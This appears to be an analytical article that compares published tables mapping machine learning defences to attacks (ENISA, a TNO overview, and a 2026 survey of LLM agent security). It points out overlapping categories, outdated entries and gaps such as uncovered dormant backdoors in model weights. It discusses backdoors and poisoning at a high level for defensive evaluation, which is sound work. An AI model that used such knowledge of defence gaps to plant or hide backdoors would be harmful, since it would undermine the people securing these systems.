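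Coverage tables for machine learning defences could easily overstate what a defence detects. A vendor whose scanner finds marked poison in image classifiers could claim to cover "backdoors", although the scanner might miss a backdoor activated by a compiler. Rows that each cover one specific type of attack make such a claim harder to sustain.

### Published tables for machine learning

Several publications already map defences to attacks on machine learning. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) is by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, 2024) is an overview for the Dutch research organisation TNO. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers systems built around language models.

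| Table | How it is arranged | What an entry means | Detection rates | Compiler attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | 37 security measures by ten stages of development and use | The measure applies at that stage | None | No separate entry |
| Brink and colleagues | Families of defences by six stages, coloured by type of attack | The literature describes the defence as protecting against that attack | None | No separate type |
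| Chu | Seven layers of an agent system by four lengths of delay between planting an attack and the harm | The number of kinds of defence that claim to cover the cell | None in the grid | No separate layer |

All three are useful for finding defences to consider, but none can show whether a defence works. ENISA notes that researchers don't evaluate these measures in a standardised way and that adaptive attackers may get around some of them. Brink and colleagues did not check whether the defences work in practice. Chu warns that the grid shows "claimed coverage, not empirical effectiveness" and that readers should treat it as an upper limit.

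ENISA's table has the widest scope, from access rights and staff training to cleaning data. For each threat, an annex also lists the weaknesses that make it possible and the measures that address them. This helps a company plan its overall security. But many of the measures apply to all ten stages, so those rows don't show where to look for an attack.

Some of its entries would also be different if they had to include their evidence. ENISA gives STRIP as an example of a check for poisoning after model evaluation, before the model goes into use. STRIP detects triggered pictures as they arrive, but a tester at that stage usually doesn't have one. ENISA also suggests defensive distillation, a training method meant to make models harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner had shown its weakness in 2017, four years before ENISA's report, and Brink and colleagues use it as their example of a defence that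 seemed more effective than it was.

Another entry is now dated. ENISA recommends enlarging the training set to dilute poisoned data, but cautions that this works better against attacks that lower accuracy than against backdoors. In 2026, Clarke and colleagues showed that extra clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

The row definitions in Brink and colleagues' overview overlap. The overview defines poisoning as manipulating the training data, and a backdoor as code added to the model that stays inactive until a specific input arrives. BadNets is a backdoor that comes from poisoned data, so a reader could look for it under either heading and might find different defences. Coverage is also uneven, because most defences in the literature are for adversarial inputs. The overview covers only models that make predictions, not those that generate text or images.

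Chu's grid comes closest to a coverage table in the sense used here, because it shows research on attacks and defences in matching cells. Chu sorted 116 papers published up to April 2026 into the grid's 28 cells and found that seven cells had no defence. Chu reports that three of these contain documented attacks.

This count is less certain than it looks. Chu's table lists papers in six of the seven cells, not three. The table includes papers of every kind, so some may not describe attacks. But the cell for dormant threats in the underlying language model isn't among Chu's three, even though it includes two papers about attacks: the BackdoorLLM benchmark and a paper on attacking individual neurons in a model. Chu also sorted the papers alone and doesn't claim that any count is exact. Two of Chu's three cells contain only one paper each, so a different reader might have left them empty.

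Chu's grid shows zero defences against dormant backdoors, although BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both look for them in language models. Chu searched for work on AI agents and excluded papers on language models alone, which would rule out most scanners of this kind. The zero means only that this search found no study, and a developer who took it to mean that no defence exists would overlook some of the better tools available.

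Filled cells can overstate coverage. Chu lists interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, as covering all four lengths of delay, but adds that their practical coverage is closer to immediate attacks only. None of the ten agent-security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that carry over from one session to another or lie dormant in the weights, so there is no common test for claims of coverage in those columns.

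Chu recommends that researchers test defences against both fixed and adaptive attackers and report false positive rates. Many papers on agent security omit these rates, and Chu points out that a defence that stops 95% of attacks would be impractical if it also blocked 40% of legitimate actions.
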